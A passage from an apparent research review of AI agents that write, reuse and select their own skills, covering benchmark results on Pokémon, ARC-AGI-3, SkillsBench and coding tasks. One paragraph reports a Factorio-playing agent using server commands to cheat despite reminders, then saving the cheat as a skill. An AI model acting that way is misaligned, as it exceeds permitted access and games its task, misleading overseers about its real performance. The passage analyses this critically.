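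The problem appeared when agents inherited sub-agents from an earlier run. Karten and colleagues checked whether each call used an item from the inherited harness or a new one. These are the averages for the version in which the Refiner kept working, with three runs per game.

| Calls that went to inherited items | Emerald | Red |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | 99.6% | 96.5% |
| Sub-agents | 100% | 6.4% |
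| Memory entries | 100% | 100% |

On Red, the agents kept using the skills and memory they had inherited, but they made only a few sub-agent calls, and just 6.4% of those went to inherited sub-agents. From around step 213, they used new sub-agents more than inherited ones. The new sub-agents succeeded less often per call because they hadn't been through the same cycle of failure and repair. The agents' progress fell behind that of the runs from scratch, and then behind that of the minimal harness.

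The 6.4% figure is imprecise because there were so few calls that a single one could shift it by several points. The reported spread of ±5.7 is nearly as large as the figure itself. Karten and colleagues say the agents abandoned the inherited sub-agents, but they don't report whether all of those sub-agents were still available. The Refiner can delete sub-agents, so some may have gone unused because they no longer existed.

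Poor sub-agents also can't easily explain the whole decline. The minimal harness has no sub-agents, so an agent that hardly ever delegates shouldn't do worse than the minimal harness just because its sub-agents are poor. A few long, disastrous calls might be enough to cause the decline. Otherwise, something else probably went wrong in those runs too, such as a bad rewrite of the system prompt.

Karten and colleagues also contradict themselves about these runs. In the main text, they say that on Red the inherited, still-refining version beat the from-scratch version at every milestone. In the appendix, they say it fell behind, and they attribute the decline to the collapse in sub-agent use. The appendix is probably more reliable because it is more detailed and includes a step number for when the trouble began, but the link between dropping the sub-agents and losing progress is tentative.

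Continual Harness suggests making the agent favour items with a good record and deleting new sub-agents that duplicate inherited ones. Neither remedy would have been needed on Emerald, where the agents used inherited sub-agents for every call. It is unclear why the same model behaved so differently in two similar games.

### Is the unused tail a waste?

A skill library could be worth writing even if the agent never uses most of it. Most of a programmer's old scripts ran once or never, which is usually fine because scripts take little effort to write and it's hard to know in advance which ones will be useful. Suppose, for illustration, that each skill takes 3,000 tokens to write and saves 1,000 tokens each time the agent calls it. If the agent writes ten skills, never calls nine of them, and calls the tenth 100 times, it saves 100,000 tokens after using 30,000 to write the library.

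The agent may also have had good reason not to use many of the unused skills. A skill for one gym has no further purpose once the agent has the badge. And since the library contains many variations on the same two search algorithms, some skills are probably old drafts of the route finder that the agent now prefers.

The results with Pro support the favourable reading. Those runs cost 40% less than runs with the minimal harness, even though the agent and Refiner wrote some skills that were never called. If the reported spending includes the Refiner's calls, as it should, the useful skills saved more than the unused ones cost. The results with Flash-Lite suggest the opposite, because its runs cost at least as much as with the minimal harness and achieved less.

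A harness that lists 200 stored items at 20 tokens each adds 4,000 tokens to every prompt. Cached text is cheap, so the larger problem may be that the agent has more chances to pick the wrong item. This may have happened in the Red runs, where new, untested sub-agents replaced ones that worked.

The funnel doesn't count the times when a neglected skill would have helped, so it can't show whether the tail is a waste. One test would be to delete every skill that an agent never called, give the smaller library to a new agent and see whether it does worse than one with the full library. Karten and colleagues haven't reported such a test, so we don't know how much of the low reuse rate is underuse.

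*Harness Continual Learning* (2026) proposes a stricter procedure. A model suggests a change to the harness, and an evaluator accepts it only if the new harness is valid, improves current performance and doesn't break anything that worked before. This should keep a library smaller. But checking that old abilities still work means repeating old tasks under the same conditions, which isn't possible in a game that never restarts.

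### Saved skills and throwaway scripts on ARC-AGI-3

In Pokémon, Gemini could draw on what it had read about the games. Karten and colleagues next used ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark whose games are new to the player and come without instructions. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, describes 135 handmade environments in which a player has to work out the rules, recover from wrong assumptions and carry what it learns from one level to the next. ARC Prize found that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 could beat a level without learning from it which actions had been right, which is knowledge a saved skill might preserve.

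The public part of the benchmark has 25 games with 183 levels. The score depends on how many actions the agent takes compared with people. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Memento 3*, give the formula. If people needed h actions to complete a level and the agent needed a, the agent's credit for the level is

e = min{1.15, (h/a)²}

The game score is a weighted average of these credits, in which the fifth level counts five times as much as the first. The score can't exceed the weighted share of levels the agent completed. Because of the square, an agent that takes twice as many actions as a person gets a quarter of the credit, and one that takes five times as many gets 4%.

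Karten and colleagues ran Continual Harness on the 25 public games with Gemini 3.1 Pro, after making three changes to the harness. First, the Refiner also ran after each completed level and each game over. Second, memory entries carried a confidence rating, from 1 for an untested guess to 5 for something the agent had confirmed repeatedly. Third, the agent could continue its reasoning after writing a skill or a note, because the harness now rebuilt the full prompt only when something changed in the game.

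The paper compared Continual Harness with a harness based on Hermes Agent, an open agent from Nous Research that also has tools for saving skills and memories. Both harnesses used the same model and the same games.

| | Continual Harness | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 20.54% | 8.25% |
| Cost | $774 | $5,674 |
| Levels completed | 64 | 70 |
| Actions on completed levels, relative to people | 1.48 times | 15.30 times |

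Hermes completed more levels but got less than half the score because the formula gives less credit for levels that take more actions. A level completed in 1.48 times the human number of actions earns about 46% of full credit, while one completed in 15.30 times the human number earns 0.4%.

Saved skills produced 62% of Continual Harness's actions, and over 80% in some of its best games. Of its tool calls, 64% replayed saved skills and 35% created or edited skills and memories, which leaves only 1% for everything else, including direct moves and sub-agents. That's hard to reconcile with the 38% of actions that didn't come from skills, unless the direct moves came in very large batches or weren't counted as tool calls.

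Hermes made 18,717 tool calls. It used 86% of them to run code and 0.07%, or about 13 calls in 25 games, to save a skill or memory. It kept rewriting the same kinds of programs, such as search algorithms and scripts for reading the grid, then throwing them away. The same model saved and replayed skills in one harness but saved almost nothing in another, even though both harnesses gave it tools for saving.

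This difference may partly be an elicitation gap, but the two harnesses also gave Gemini different choices. In Continual Harness, the listed tools let the agent take actions, run or edit a skill, run or edit a sub-agent, and edit memory. No tool runs a piece of code just once, so the agent has to save a search algorithm as a skill before running it. In Hermes, running code directly is the easiest option. The 62% may therefore reflect the available tools more than Gemini's judgement of what is worth keeping.

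The 62% is also a share of actions, not of saved skills, so a skill that the agent ran only once to make forty moves would count forty times. The number of skills the agent called more than once would be more informative and would show whether the create-and-forget funnel appeared here too.

How quickly the agent worked out a game's rules could explain both its score and its use of skills, so the high scores in the games where it used skills most don't show that skills caused them. An agent has to understand a game before it can write a good skill for playing it, and until then it has to keep exploring. In lp85, for example, the Refiner wrote most of the early memory entries by rereading the record of play, and the agent turned to its skills once the rules were clear.

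The comparison with Hermes has other weaknesses. Karten and colleagues were testing their own system against a rival they had set up themselves, and each harness played each game once. The stopping rules also differed. A Continual Harness game ended if the agent took more than five times the human number of actions on a level, took more than 5,000 actions in total or spent more than $100. Hermes could continue for 10,000 actions.

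The first of these limits makes the action ratios hard to compare. Continual Harness could hardly complete a level using more than five times as many actions as a human, because the game would already have ended. Hermes could complete one using fifty times as many, and a few such levels would raise its average. The limits also kept Continual Harness from spending money on long, hopeless attempts, which must explain some of the sevenfold difference in cost. The score is the most trustworthy part of the comparison, because levels that take more than five times the human number of actions earn almost nothing, so the stopping rule probably explains little of the difference in score.

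The official scorecards support the figures for Continual Harness itself. Zhao and colleagues list a score of 20.5, with 64 of the 183 levels completed and three of the 25 games finished. In their breakdown, six games supplied about three-quarters of the total, and eight games scored zero. With results that uneven and only one run of each game, a second attempt could give a noticeably different average.

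### Harnesses that leave less to the agent's choice

Other systems have since scored far higher on the same public games. Zhao and colleagues list 78.4 for OPINE-World, 85.1 for NOOA, 99.0 for baseline1 and 100.0 for their own Memento 3. Memento 3 used Claude Opus 5, a stronger model than Gemini 3.1 Pro, so its higher score can't be attributed to the harness alone.

Memento 3 has the agent reuse the program it has made whenever it has a plan to follow. The agent keeps one rulebook in plain language and one program that simulates the game according to those rules. Before the progam can be used for planning, it has to reproduce every frame of the recorded play exactly, and the model has to judge that it matches the rulebook. A planner then searches the simulation for a route to the goal and follows it, stopping as soon as the real game does something the program didn't predict. When there is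 no plan to follow, the agent explores.

Zhao and colleagues also removed the rulebook in three games and kept everything else the same. The program was enough for the agent to complete every level in these games, but with the rulebook it used 9% fewer actions and 18% fewer turns.

In *Prime Agent*, Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built Continual Harness into a larger system and found another case where the harness changed how much a model built for itself. The task was to train a small language model to a fixed standard in as few steps as possible. In Prime Agent, the model Kimi K3 wrote a function for running experiments and used it for about ninety trial runs and all 19 of its confirmed records. In its developer's own harness, it edited files directly and built no such tool. Across the three models tested, however, the differences in final records between harnesses were small compared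 with the noise, so building and reusing a tool did not clearly improve the result.

Agents can also reuse skills they shouldn't. In the same paper, an agent playing the factory game Factorio discovered that it could use server commands to put resources straight into its machines. It did this despite regular reminders not to cheat, then saved the method as a skill. Each time the agent used that skill to cheat, its reuse rate would have risen.

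Karten and colleagues conclude that models underuse many of Prime Agent's features because nobody has trained them to use them, but they don't report how many opportunities the models missed. They caution that their ARC-AGI-3 results, which reach 95.5%, don't isolate the effect of the harness. When they ran Claude Code and Codex themselves, they got lower scores than Anthropic and OpenAI had published, so they used the published scores for comparison.

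In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%. This is the cleanest evidence that the harness matters, though the test had little to do with skills. ARC Prize measured both scores on the Semi-Private set, whose games differ from the 25 public ones, so neither is comparable with the figures above.

In the Standard harness, which gave the lower score, Astra had to decide what to write in its notes and carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness, which gave the higher one, preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations automatically. The two best scores came from different reasoning-effort settings, but the gap is just as clear with both at the maximum setting, where Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% in the Provider Adapter harness.

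The reasoning setting greatly affected Astra's score when it had to keep its own notes. Across settings, the score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the Standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% in the Provider Adapter. Astra could evidently solve nearly all of these games, and much of its trouble in the Standard harness came from having to choose what to remember.

Astra also wrote tools in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could run code. It started the maze game tu93 by writing a navigation program, then wrote others for combat and for predicting the movements of patrols. A fourth program checked its predictions against what happened in the game. ARC Prize doesn't say how often Astra reused any of them.

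## Whether skills that agents write for themselves improve results

Testing whether self-written skills help requires running the same agent on the same tasks with and without them, because an agent can call a saved skill hundreds of times and still do no better than it would without it. Researchers who have made this comparison report both large losses and clear gains, and much of the difference seems to depend on when the agent wrote the skill.

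### SkillsBench: writing the skill before trying the task

The broadest test is *SkillsBench*, by Li, Chen and colleagues (2026). Its current version has 87 tasks from professional work, such as identifying flood-prone rivers from government records or analysing a hedge fund's filings. Each task runs in its own software container, and a fixed script marks the result as pass or fail. Each task also comes with curated skills, which human reviewers have checked. These skills have to explain how to approach a class of problems without giving away the answer to the task.

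Li and colleagues ran 18 combinations of model and harness on every task, three times with the curated skills and three times without. The skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. In the flood task, agents without a skill improvised their statistics and passed 1.9% of the time. With the curated skill, which specified the distribution that US government hydrologists use and the code for fitting it, they passed 68.5% of the time. An ordinary skill from the internet would probably help less, because Li and colleagues chose skills from the top quarter of their quality ratings and favoured tasks that a skill makes much easier.

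They tested self-generated skills on three of the combinations, using two separate sessions. In the first, an agent received the task, its files and a skill from Anthropic about how to write skills. It was told to write one or more skills for this type of task, but not to solve the task itself. In the second, a fresh agent attempted the task with those skills in place of the curated ones, without seeing the first agent's reasoning.

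| Agent and model | No skills | Self-generated skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

All three did worse with their own skills than with none. In the first version of the benchmark, from February 2026, the average loss was 1.3 points across five combinations, and Opus 4.6 gained 1.4. In that version, the agent wrote down the relevant procedures and then solved the task in the same session. Both the test method and the models have changed since then, so the larger losses don't show that newer models write worse skills.

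In both versions, the model writes the skill before it has tried the task, so the test mainly measures what the model already knows and doesn't show whether an agent can learn a useful skill from experience. For example, a model can put the right flood distribution in a skill only if it already knows that distribution, in which case it may well use it without the skill. Li and colleagues originally concluded that models can't reliably write the procedures that help them, which is broader than this evidence supports. Jiang and colleagues treat such explanations of the first version's results as hypotheses and ask for replication on other benchmarks.

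### Bad skills and unread ones

It is still odd that the generated skills made results worse. To look for reasons, Li and colleagues audited twelve Codex and Gemini attempts, chosen mostly because results differed widely between conditions. In ten of them, the agent never listed, opened or mentioned the generated skills. The harnesses point agents to curated skills, but these agents may not have known that the generated ones existed.

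This can't easily explain the lower scores, however, because an agent that never sees a skill is working without one and should pass about as often as the baseline, not 11 points less often. Missing results could account for a little of the gap. Codex lacks 3 of its 261 results and Gemini lacks 8, which would lower their scores by at most 1.1 and 3.1 points if they counted as failures. The audited attempts may also be atypical, or the runs may have differed from the baseline in some other way. Until someone explains the gap, its size is weak evidence of how good the skills were.

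Claude Code had a different problem. Its two sessions ran one after the other in the same trial, so writing the skill could use up time needed for the task. In a 3D model export task, the first agent produced a correct file but left it in a temporary folder because it had been told not to solve the task. The skill was still unwritten when the trial's log ended. The test procedure caused this failure, so it doesn't reflect the quality of the skill.

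The audit did find some incorrect skills. One, for calculating the mass of a scanned object, gave the scan's units as millimetres and included a script that converted them. Two agents ran the script without questioning it and got a mass that was wrong by a factor of 1,000. The curated skill included a warning against this assumption. But ten days later, the benchmark's maintainers changed the marking script to also accept the millimetre reading, so even this example is not clear-cut.

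The most successful self-generated skill was for stopping a web page's layout from jumping around. Agents passed every time with it and never with the curated skill. But the agent that wrote it had worked in the same container that the marking script would check. The skill listed the faulty components and each element the script would inspect, which made it closer to an answer key than a reusable method.

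Researchers can check whether a skill is bad or just unused by instructing the agent to read it. If results improve, the skill was good but underused. If the agent follows the skill and results still don't improve, the skill is probably at fault. *OpenSkillEval* (2026) found that Opus 4.6 read a supplied skill only about 20% of the time, and that telling agents to use the skill raised the average read rate to 94%. In the self-generated condition of SkillsBench, the second agent got only the normal task instructions.

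### MUSE-Autoskill: writing the skill after a success

In *MUSE-Autoskill*, Lin, Li and colleagues at ByteDance (2026) tested agents on 75 SkillsBench tasks, running all of them, including Claude Code, on GPT-5.5. An agent first attempted each task without skills. If the attempt gave it something usable to learn from, it turned the record of that attempt into a skill, then did the same task five more times with the skill available. A task for which the agent had no skill counted as zero.

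| Agent, all with GPT-5.5 | No skills | Self-written skills | Human-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE-Autoskill | 47.0% | 53.4% | 59.7% |
| Codex | 44.8% | 47.5% | 57.6% |
| Claude Code | 42.4% | 44.3% | 56.2% |

Every agent improved. Codex with GPT-5.5, which appears in both studies, lost 11.3 points with skills written before trying the task but gained 2.7 with skills written after a successful attempt. This is the closest the two studies come to a direct test of timing, but they also differed in other ways, including the tasks and how the agent received its skills. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) compared two versions of SkillsBench and found that even some shared tasks had new instructions, skills or environments. Comparing the gain within each study is safer than comparing scores across them, but the gains may still reflect differences in the tasks.

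MUSE-Autoskill wrote usable skills for 47 of the 75 tasks. On those 47, it scored 74.9% without skills, 85.2% with its own skills and 81.2% with human-written ones. Its score without skills across all 75 tasks was 47.0%. Both scores without skills are equivalent to about 35.2 tasks, so it must have scored almost nothing on the other 28.

The self-written skills therefore made the agent more reliable at tasks it could already do some of the time, but did not help with the 28 tasks it had never managed, because it had no success to learn from. With human-written skills, it scored about 24% on those 28 tasks, which accounts for all of their overall advantage over self-written skills. Lin and colleagues suggest that agents should also try to draw partial lessons from failed attempts.

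The test favored the self-written skills because the agent used each one on the task it came from. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that this may overstate the gains. They inspected all 50 of MUSE-Autoskill's skill packages and found no stored answers, but some contained file names, folder locations or numerical ranges from the original attempt. Such a skill might not work on a similar task with different files.

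On SkillLearnBench, which has several variations of each of 20 tasks, MUSE-Autoskill solved 43 of 100 cases without skills, 48 with skills it wrote itself and 72 with human-written ones. It tried each case only once under each condition, so the gain of five from its own skills could be chance. The gain of 29 from human-written skills is less likely to be.

### Coding agents that make tools during a task

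A coding agent can also write tools for a single problem and discard them afterwards. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Live-SWE-agent*, started with a program of about 100 lines that lets a model use a command line. They added instructions for writing scripts as tools and a reminder after every step to consider whether a new tool would help.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects, GPT-5-Mini, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each solved between 3.2 and 4.8 percentage points more when they could write their own tools than with the command line alone. Sonnet 4.5 went from 70.6% to 75.4%. On the harder SWE-Bench Pro, it reached 45.8% with its own tools, compared with 43.6% in a harness that had nearly 7,000 lines of code and tools designed by people.

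The command line can already do most of what these tools do, but an agent can make fewer mistakes with a tool. The usual command for replacing text in a file reports success even when the text isn't there, so an agent may think it has fixed something when it has changed nothing. One editing tool the model wrote prints a warning instead. Other tools meet a need specific to one project, such as a script that prints library catalogue records in readable form.

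Weaker models did not always benefit. Xia and colleagues compared several models on a random 50 of the 500 problems.

| Model | Command line only | With tool-making |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Nano | 44% | 14% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 60% | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 60% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62% | 76% |

Each problem in this sample is worth two points, so the smaller differences mean little. GPT-5-Mini lost two points on the sample but gained on the full set, and Sonnet 4.5 gained 14 points on the sample but only 4.8 on the full set. GPT-5-Nano's loss of 15 problems is too large to be chance. Xia and colleagues found that it didn't understand what the tools were for and often got stuck in loops. Gemini Flash-Lite showed a similar pattern in Continual Harness.

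The reminder to reflect seems to matter more than the opening instructions that allow tool-making. On the same 50 problems, Sonnet 4.5 solved 62% without tool-making, 64% with the opening instructions alone and 76% with the reminder as well. The reminder barely changed the average number of tools it made per problem, from 2.9 to 3.3. The extra reflection may have led Sonnet to make better tools, and may also have helped it think about the problem whether or not it made a tool. A run with reminders to reflect but no tool-making would help separate these explanations.

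### Earlier libraries that went almost unused

Before agents had skill folders, researchers built "library-learning" systems meant to save useful pieces of one solution for use in later ones. In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) checked whether two such systems for mathematics reused what they saved.

LEGO-Prover writes formal proofs and saves lemmas, which are small proven results that can form part of a larger proof. Of the more than 20,000 lemmas it saved, only 1,233 appeared in the prompts for the final, successful attempts, and just one appeared word for word in two solutions. TroVE saves Python functions while answering maths questions. After 3,201 questions, its libraries held 15 functions. It had reused two of them, a check for perfect squares and a check for primes, in a total of three correct answers.

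Both systems nevertheless reported higher accuracy than their baselines. Later audits traced most of that advantage to extra computation. In *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025), Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si estimated that each LEGO-Prover attempt cost about six times as much as a baseline attempt with GPT-4o. On a fifth of the test problems, LEGO-Prover solved 29.3% and the baseline 23.1% with the same number of attempts, but LEGO-Prover solved only 23.8% when both had the same budget.

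In the original comparison, TroVE scored 20% on MATH and the baseline scored 12%. In *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH*, Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025) gave the baseline the same 15 tries per question as TroVE, and its score doubled to 24%. TroVE reached 25% after they corrected an error in how it chose its final answer. The remaining one-point difference was not statistically significant.

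Extra computation is less likely to explain the newer gains. With tool-making, Sonnet 4.5's average cost per problem rose from $0.56 to $0.68, while GPT-5's fell slightly. MUSE-Autoskill used a median of 364,000 tokens to write a skill and 499,000 for each run with it, compared with 579,000 for a run without skills. Over five runs, both approaches total about 2.9 million tokens, but the total with the skill leaves out the first attempt, which the agent needed as material for writing it.

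The models in the audits may have reused few skills because few would have helped. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspected that the maths questions were too varied for a library to help, and that Python's standard packages already covered what the questions had in common. GPT-4o-mini could use the lemmas that LEGO-Prover supplied, and 13 of 189 proofs contained one copied word for word. But it never used the same lemma in two proofs, which suggests that the lemmas were too specific.

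More recent work has found more reuse, at least where similar situations recur. *Skill-Pro* (2026) reports higher reuse rates than for several memory systems, including when the difficulty changes or another model takes over. Its tests include the simulated household ALFWorld and the code-breaking game Mastermind. Karten and colleagues also found heavy reuse in Pokémon, but only of a small part of the library. The older audits used models such as GPT-4o and the small CodeLlama, so both the models and the tasks may have contributed to the change.

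### What made some skills useful

Feedback from doing the task seems to be the most important factor in whether a self-written skill helps. An agent that has finished a task has a record of which file format worked, which command failed and how long each step took. But a method that worked once may not work reliably. In a task about controlling a heating system, MUSE-Autoskill passed four times in five without a skill and once in five with the skill it had written. The skill's instructions were to estimate the settings from a short calibration period. This had worked in the original attempt, but in later runs random variation sometimes produced unstable settings. Testing the skill several times before saving it would probably have exposed the problem.

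MUSE-Autoskill checks skills before saving them, and any skill that comes with automatic tests must pass them. But only 8% of its skill packages had such tests, and 90% were a single file of written instructions, which the system checked less strictly. Automatic tests can therefore explain little of the system's overall gain, though they make sense for skills that contain code.

Results also depend on how the skills are written. Lin and colleagues gave each agent's skills to another agent, Hermes, which also ran on GPT-5.5. Hermes scored 37.2% without skills, 37.0% with those from Codex and 51.9% with those from MUSE-Autoskill. Both sets covered 47 tasks and came from the agents' own attempts, so skills based on experience don't always help. The MUSE-Autoskill skills were longer, with a median of 310 lines against 128 for Codex, and the extra lines covered input formats, known failures and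 ways to check the result. Since every agent used the same model, the test doesn't show whether a weaker model could follow these instructions.

Human-written skills helped mainly by supplying knowledge the agent lacked. Where the agent had already succeeded, its own notes could be just as useful. For example, on a task to write a controller that keeps a car at a safe speed and distance, the curated skill in SkillsBench lowered the average pass rate by 5.6 points, partly because it led agents to use unnecessarily heavy methods. The skill that MUSE-Autoskill's agent wrote for itself recorded an equation, advice on tuning it and the required file format, and raised the agent's passes from two in five to five in five.

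That comparison favours the self-written skill, though, because the human-written skill had to cover a whole class of problems, while MUSE-Autoskill only had to write for the problem it had just solved. A fairer test would have both humans and MUSE-Autoskill write skills from one set of tasks, then try those skills on a different set that needs the same methods.

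## Failures to load the right skill, and harm from the wrong one

When an agent does badly with a skill it wrote, the cause may be the skill or how the agent used it. Several groups in 2026 separated the decision to use a skill from the ability to write one by giving agents skills that people had written or that came with a benchmark.

An agent sees only a skill's name and short description when it decides whether to open the skill's file, and it is also planning commands, reading other files and trying to finish the job. *Lost in Implicit Routing* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) calls this implicit routing and measures how well it works as the list of skills gets longer.

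### Relevant skills that agents stopped opening

Liu and colleagues tested three open-weight models (GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5) on 82 SkillsBench tasks. They always installed the one to seven skills relevant to each task, then added up to 1,000 irrelevant skills from a public skill market. Each model tried every task three times with each size of library. The figures are averages across the three models.

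| Irrelevant skills added | Relevant skills opened | Runs that opened no skill | Tasks solved at least once in three tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.6% | 9.3% | 51.6% |
| 10 | 68.2% | 12.7% | 54.3% |
| 100 | 53.3% | 27.3% | 49.4% |
| 1,000 | 27.4% | 51.6% | 38.6% |

Agents ignored about a quarter of the relevant skills even when nothing else was on the list. With 1,000 irrelevant skills, half the runs opened no skill. Only about 7% of runs at that size opened an irrelevant skill, so the agents rarely chose a wrong one instead. The prompt had told them that they "MUST check if any skill matches the task" before running commands.

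The success rate fell more slowly because the agents could often solve tasks without the skills. Without any skills, the three models solved an average of 29.2% of tasks. Installing the relevant skills therefore raised the success rate by about 22 percentage points when no other skills were listed, but by only 9 points when 1,000 others were.

A smaller test on 37 tasks used stronger models. Adding 1,000 irrelevant skills cut the share of relevant skills that Claude Opus 4.6 opened from 81.3% to 30.9%, but Opus solved only one fewer task. Gemini 3.1 Pro's share fell from 77.4% to 43.0%, and it solved three fewer tasks. GPT-5.4's share fell from 76.2% to 49.3%, and it solved four fewer. Opus may not have needed many of the skills it ignored, in which case ignoring them wasn't underuse. It's hard to tell, because Liu and colleagues list no run of Opus on these tasks without skills. All three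 models now have newer versions, which may do better.

### Selecting skills as a separate job

The models could usually recognise the right skills when that was all they had to do. Liu and colleagues gave them the task and the full list of skills, and asked them only to name up to five useful ones. With 1,000 irrelevant skills on the list, the models named 73.9% of the relevant ones on average. GLM-5 named 82.5%, but opened only 20.9% when it had to choose skills while doing the task.

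Liu and colleagues never put the full text of the right skill into the prompt, the simplest way to test whether loading was the problem. In their closest test, a model chose a shortlist of up to five skills before work began, and the agent saw only those. With 1,000 irrelevant skills in the library, agents with a shortlist opened 62.0% of the relevant skills and solved 51.6% of the tasks, as many as they had solved with no irrelevant skills installed.

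The shortlist also cut the average run from about 2 million tokens to 547,000, because the agent no longer had a thousand skill descriptions in its context at every step. Choosing the shortlist typically took 19 seconds. However, an agent can't open a skill that the shortlist leaves out, even if it needs that skill later in the task.

To find out why long lists caused trouble, Liu and colleagues replaced the irrelevant entries with meaningless placeholders of about the same length. On a subset of ten tasks, this raised the share of relevant skills opened from 18.6% to 63.9%, so prompt length can't be the main problem. Hiding only the descriptions worked nearly as well. Liu and colleagues suggest that each description acts as a conditional instruction ("use this when..."), and that the agent struggles to keep track of a thousand of them while doing something else.

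That may be right, but the placeholders also made the choice much easier, because three readable entries stand out among a thousand blank ones. The test therefore can't separate the distraction of the other descriptions from the difficulty of finding the right one among them.

### Similar skills in a growing library

Most of the irrelevant skills in that experiment had little to do with the task. A library that an agent builds is likely to contain more near-duplicates, such as the many route finders in Continual Harness. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (Li, January 2026) tested the harder choice between similar skills, using artificial libraries of 5 to 200 skills. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both much older models, had to name the one correct skill for each request.

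Their accuracy was above 90% with up to 20 skills, then fell to about 20% with 200. Li fitted this curve to the results:

accuracy ≈ α / (1 + (N/κ)^γ)

N is the number of skills, and α is the accuracy with a small library. κ is the number of skills at which accuracy falls to half of α, and γ controls how steeply it falls. For GPT-4o, κ was 83.5. The fitted curve declines fairly gradually, from roughly 72% accuracy at 42 skills to 48% at 84 and 20% at 200, although Li calls the decline a phase transition.

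Accuracy depended on the similarity of the skills as well as their number. With 20 clearly different skills, both models chose correctly every time. When Li kept the total at 20 but made half of them look-alikes, accuracy fell by 18 to 30 points. For example, a request to add numbers might come with both calculate_sum and compute_average. In large libraries, having the model choose a group of skills first and then a skill within it raised accuracy from about 45% to 85% for GPT-4o-mini and from about 63% to 72% for GPT-4o.

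Some of these errors would do no harm in practice. The grouped libraries included near-synonyms such as "Calculate Sum" and "Sum Numbers", but only one counted as correct. An agent that opened the other would probably still get the right answer.

Li's models did far worse at choosing among 200 skills than Liu and colleagues' models did among 1,000, even though both studies tested only selection. Liu and colleagues' newer models could name five skills instead of one and had fewer similar skills to tell apart, so the results don't really conflict. For skill libraries that models build themselves, the results suggest that merging old drafts may matter more than limiting the total number of skills.

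*Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that choosing the wrong skill sometimes makes little difference. The researchers gave agents a pool of skills for each task, only one of which matched it, and increased the pool from 5 skills to 100. The matching skill fell from 29.6% to 3.3% of the skills agents used, but their success rate stayed about the same. A related skill could still provide useful steps, and opening the right one didn't guarantee success.

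The 3.3% is surprising because Liu and colleagues also tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and at least 90% of the skills these models opened were relevant when 100 irrelevant skills were available. The harness, the tasks or the way of counting must explain the difference. For example, an agent that looks through thirty files to find one match will score about 3%, even though it has found the right skill.

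### Relevant skills that made results worse

An agent can also open a relevant skill and do worse because of it. In *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 307 such cases from SkillsBench and SWE-Skills-Bench, a set of software tasks. They ran Claude Opus 4.6 on the same task with different skills or none. The skills included the benchmarks' own and public ones with similar descriptions.

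They counted 125 functional failures, in which the run with the skill failed and a comparison run passed. In the other 182 cases, both runs passed, but the run with the skill was much less efficient, meaning it used more tokens and more time than the comparison run, and more than twice as much of at least one.

| Main cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| **Functional failures** | **125** |
| The agent got a required part of the task wrong, left it out or ran out of budget | 86 |
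| It put its work in the wrong place | 24 |
| It worked in a different software environment from the one used for marking | 13 |
| The skill didn't suit the task | 2 |
| **Efficiency failures** | **182** |
| The agent did unnecessary exploration, construction or checking | 114 |
| The skill's text made each model call more expensive | 46 |
| The agent had to install or repair software that the skill relied on | 22 |

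In one task, the agent had to build a program that answers questions from documents. The program had to let users configure how it split and searched the documents, as well as the settings of the model that wrote the answers. The example in the skill covered the document settings but not the model settings. The agent followed the example and left out the model settings, so it failed the task. In the comparison run, the agent included them.

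Excessive checking was the most common cause of inefficiency, with 67 cases. Skills often contain checklists, and the agent treated optional checks as compulsory. An instruction to run the full test suite and fix every failure makes sense for a large change but wastes a lot of time after a one-line correction.

Dong and colleagues added only public skills whose descriptions closely matched those of the benchmark's own skills, so the agent had few irrelevant skills to open. The two cases of an unsuitable skill therefore don't show that agents rarely open irrelevant ones. A better search wouldn't prevent all the harm, because it would still return most of the skills involved in the other functional failures.

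The 307 cases also don't show how often skills cause harm, because the researchers searched for bad outcomes. For 87 of the 125 functional failures, the comparison run used another skill, so the agent might also have failed without any skill. When a case rests on one run that passed and one that failed, the difference could be due to chance. Dong and colleagues inspected every case and removed the ambiguous ones, but a person reading two logs can't always tell whether a bad instruction or an ordinary slip caused the failure. In one case, the agent reported net exports as a fraction of GDP instead of a percentage, a mistake it could easily have made without a skill.

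### Skills that record only successes

Agents often write skills from their own successful runs. *When Not to Imitate* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that such skills describe how a past task went but not when the same method would be wrong. When a new task looks similar but needs a different tool, the skill can make the model more confident in the old tool. The paper calls this the skill imitation trap.

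They measured it just before the model wrote the name of a tool. At that point, the model gives every possible next token a score, known as a logit, and a higher score means a higher probability. The wrong-tool margin is

m = (highest logit for a wrong but similar tool) − (highest logit for the correct tool or for using no tool)

A positive margin means the model prefers a wrong tool. The margin was 7.31 with no skills and 10.71, or 47% higher, with two skills from past successes. This percentage does not measure the change in the number of wrong calls.

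A logit margin of m means odds of e^m to 1 in favour of the wrong option, so the rise took the odds from about 1,500 to 1 to about 45,000 to 1. The odds already strongly favoured the wrong tool before the model received any skills, so the increase may have changed few of its actual choices.

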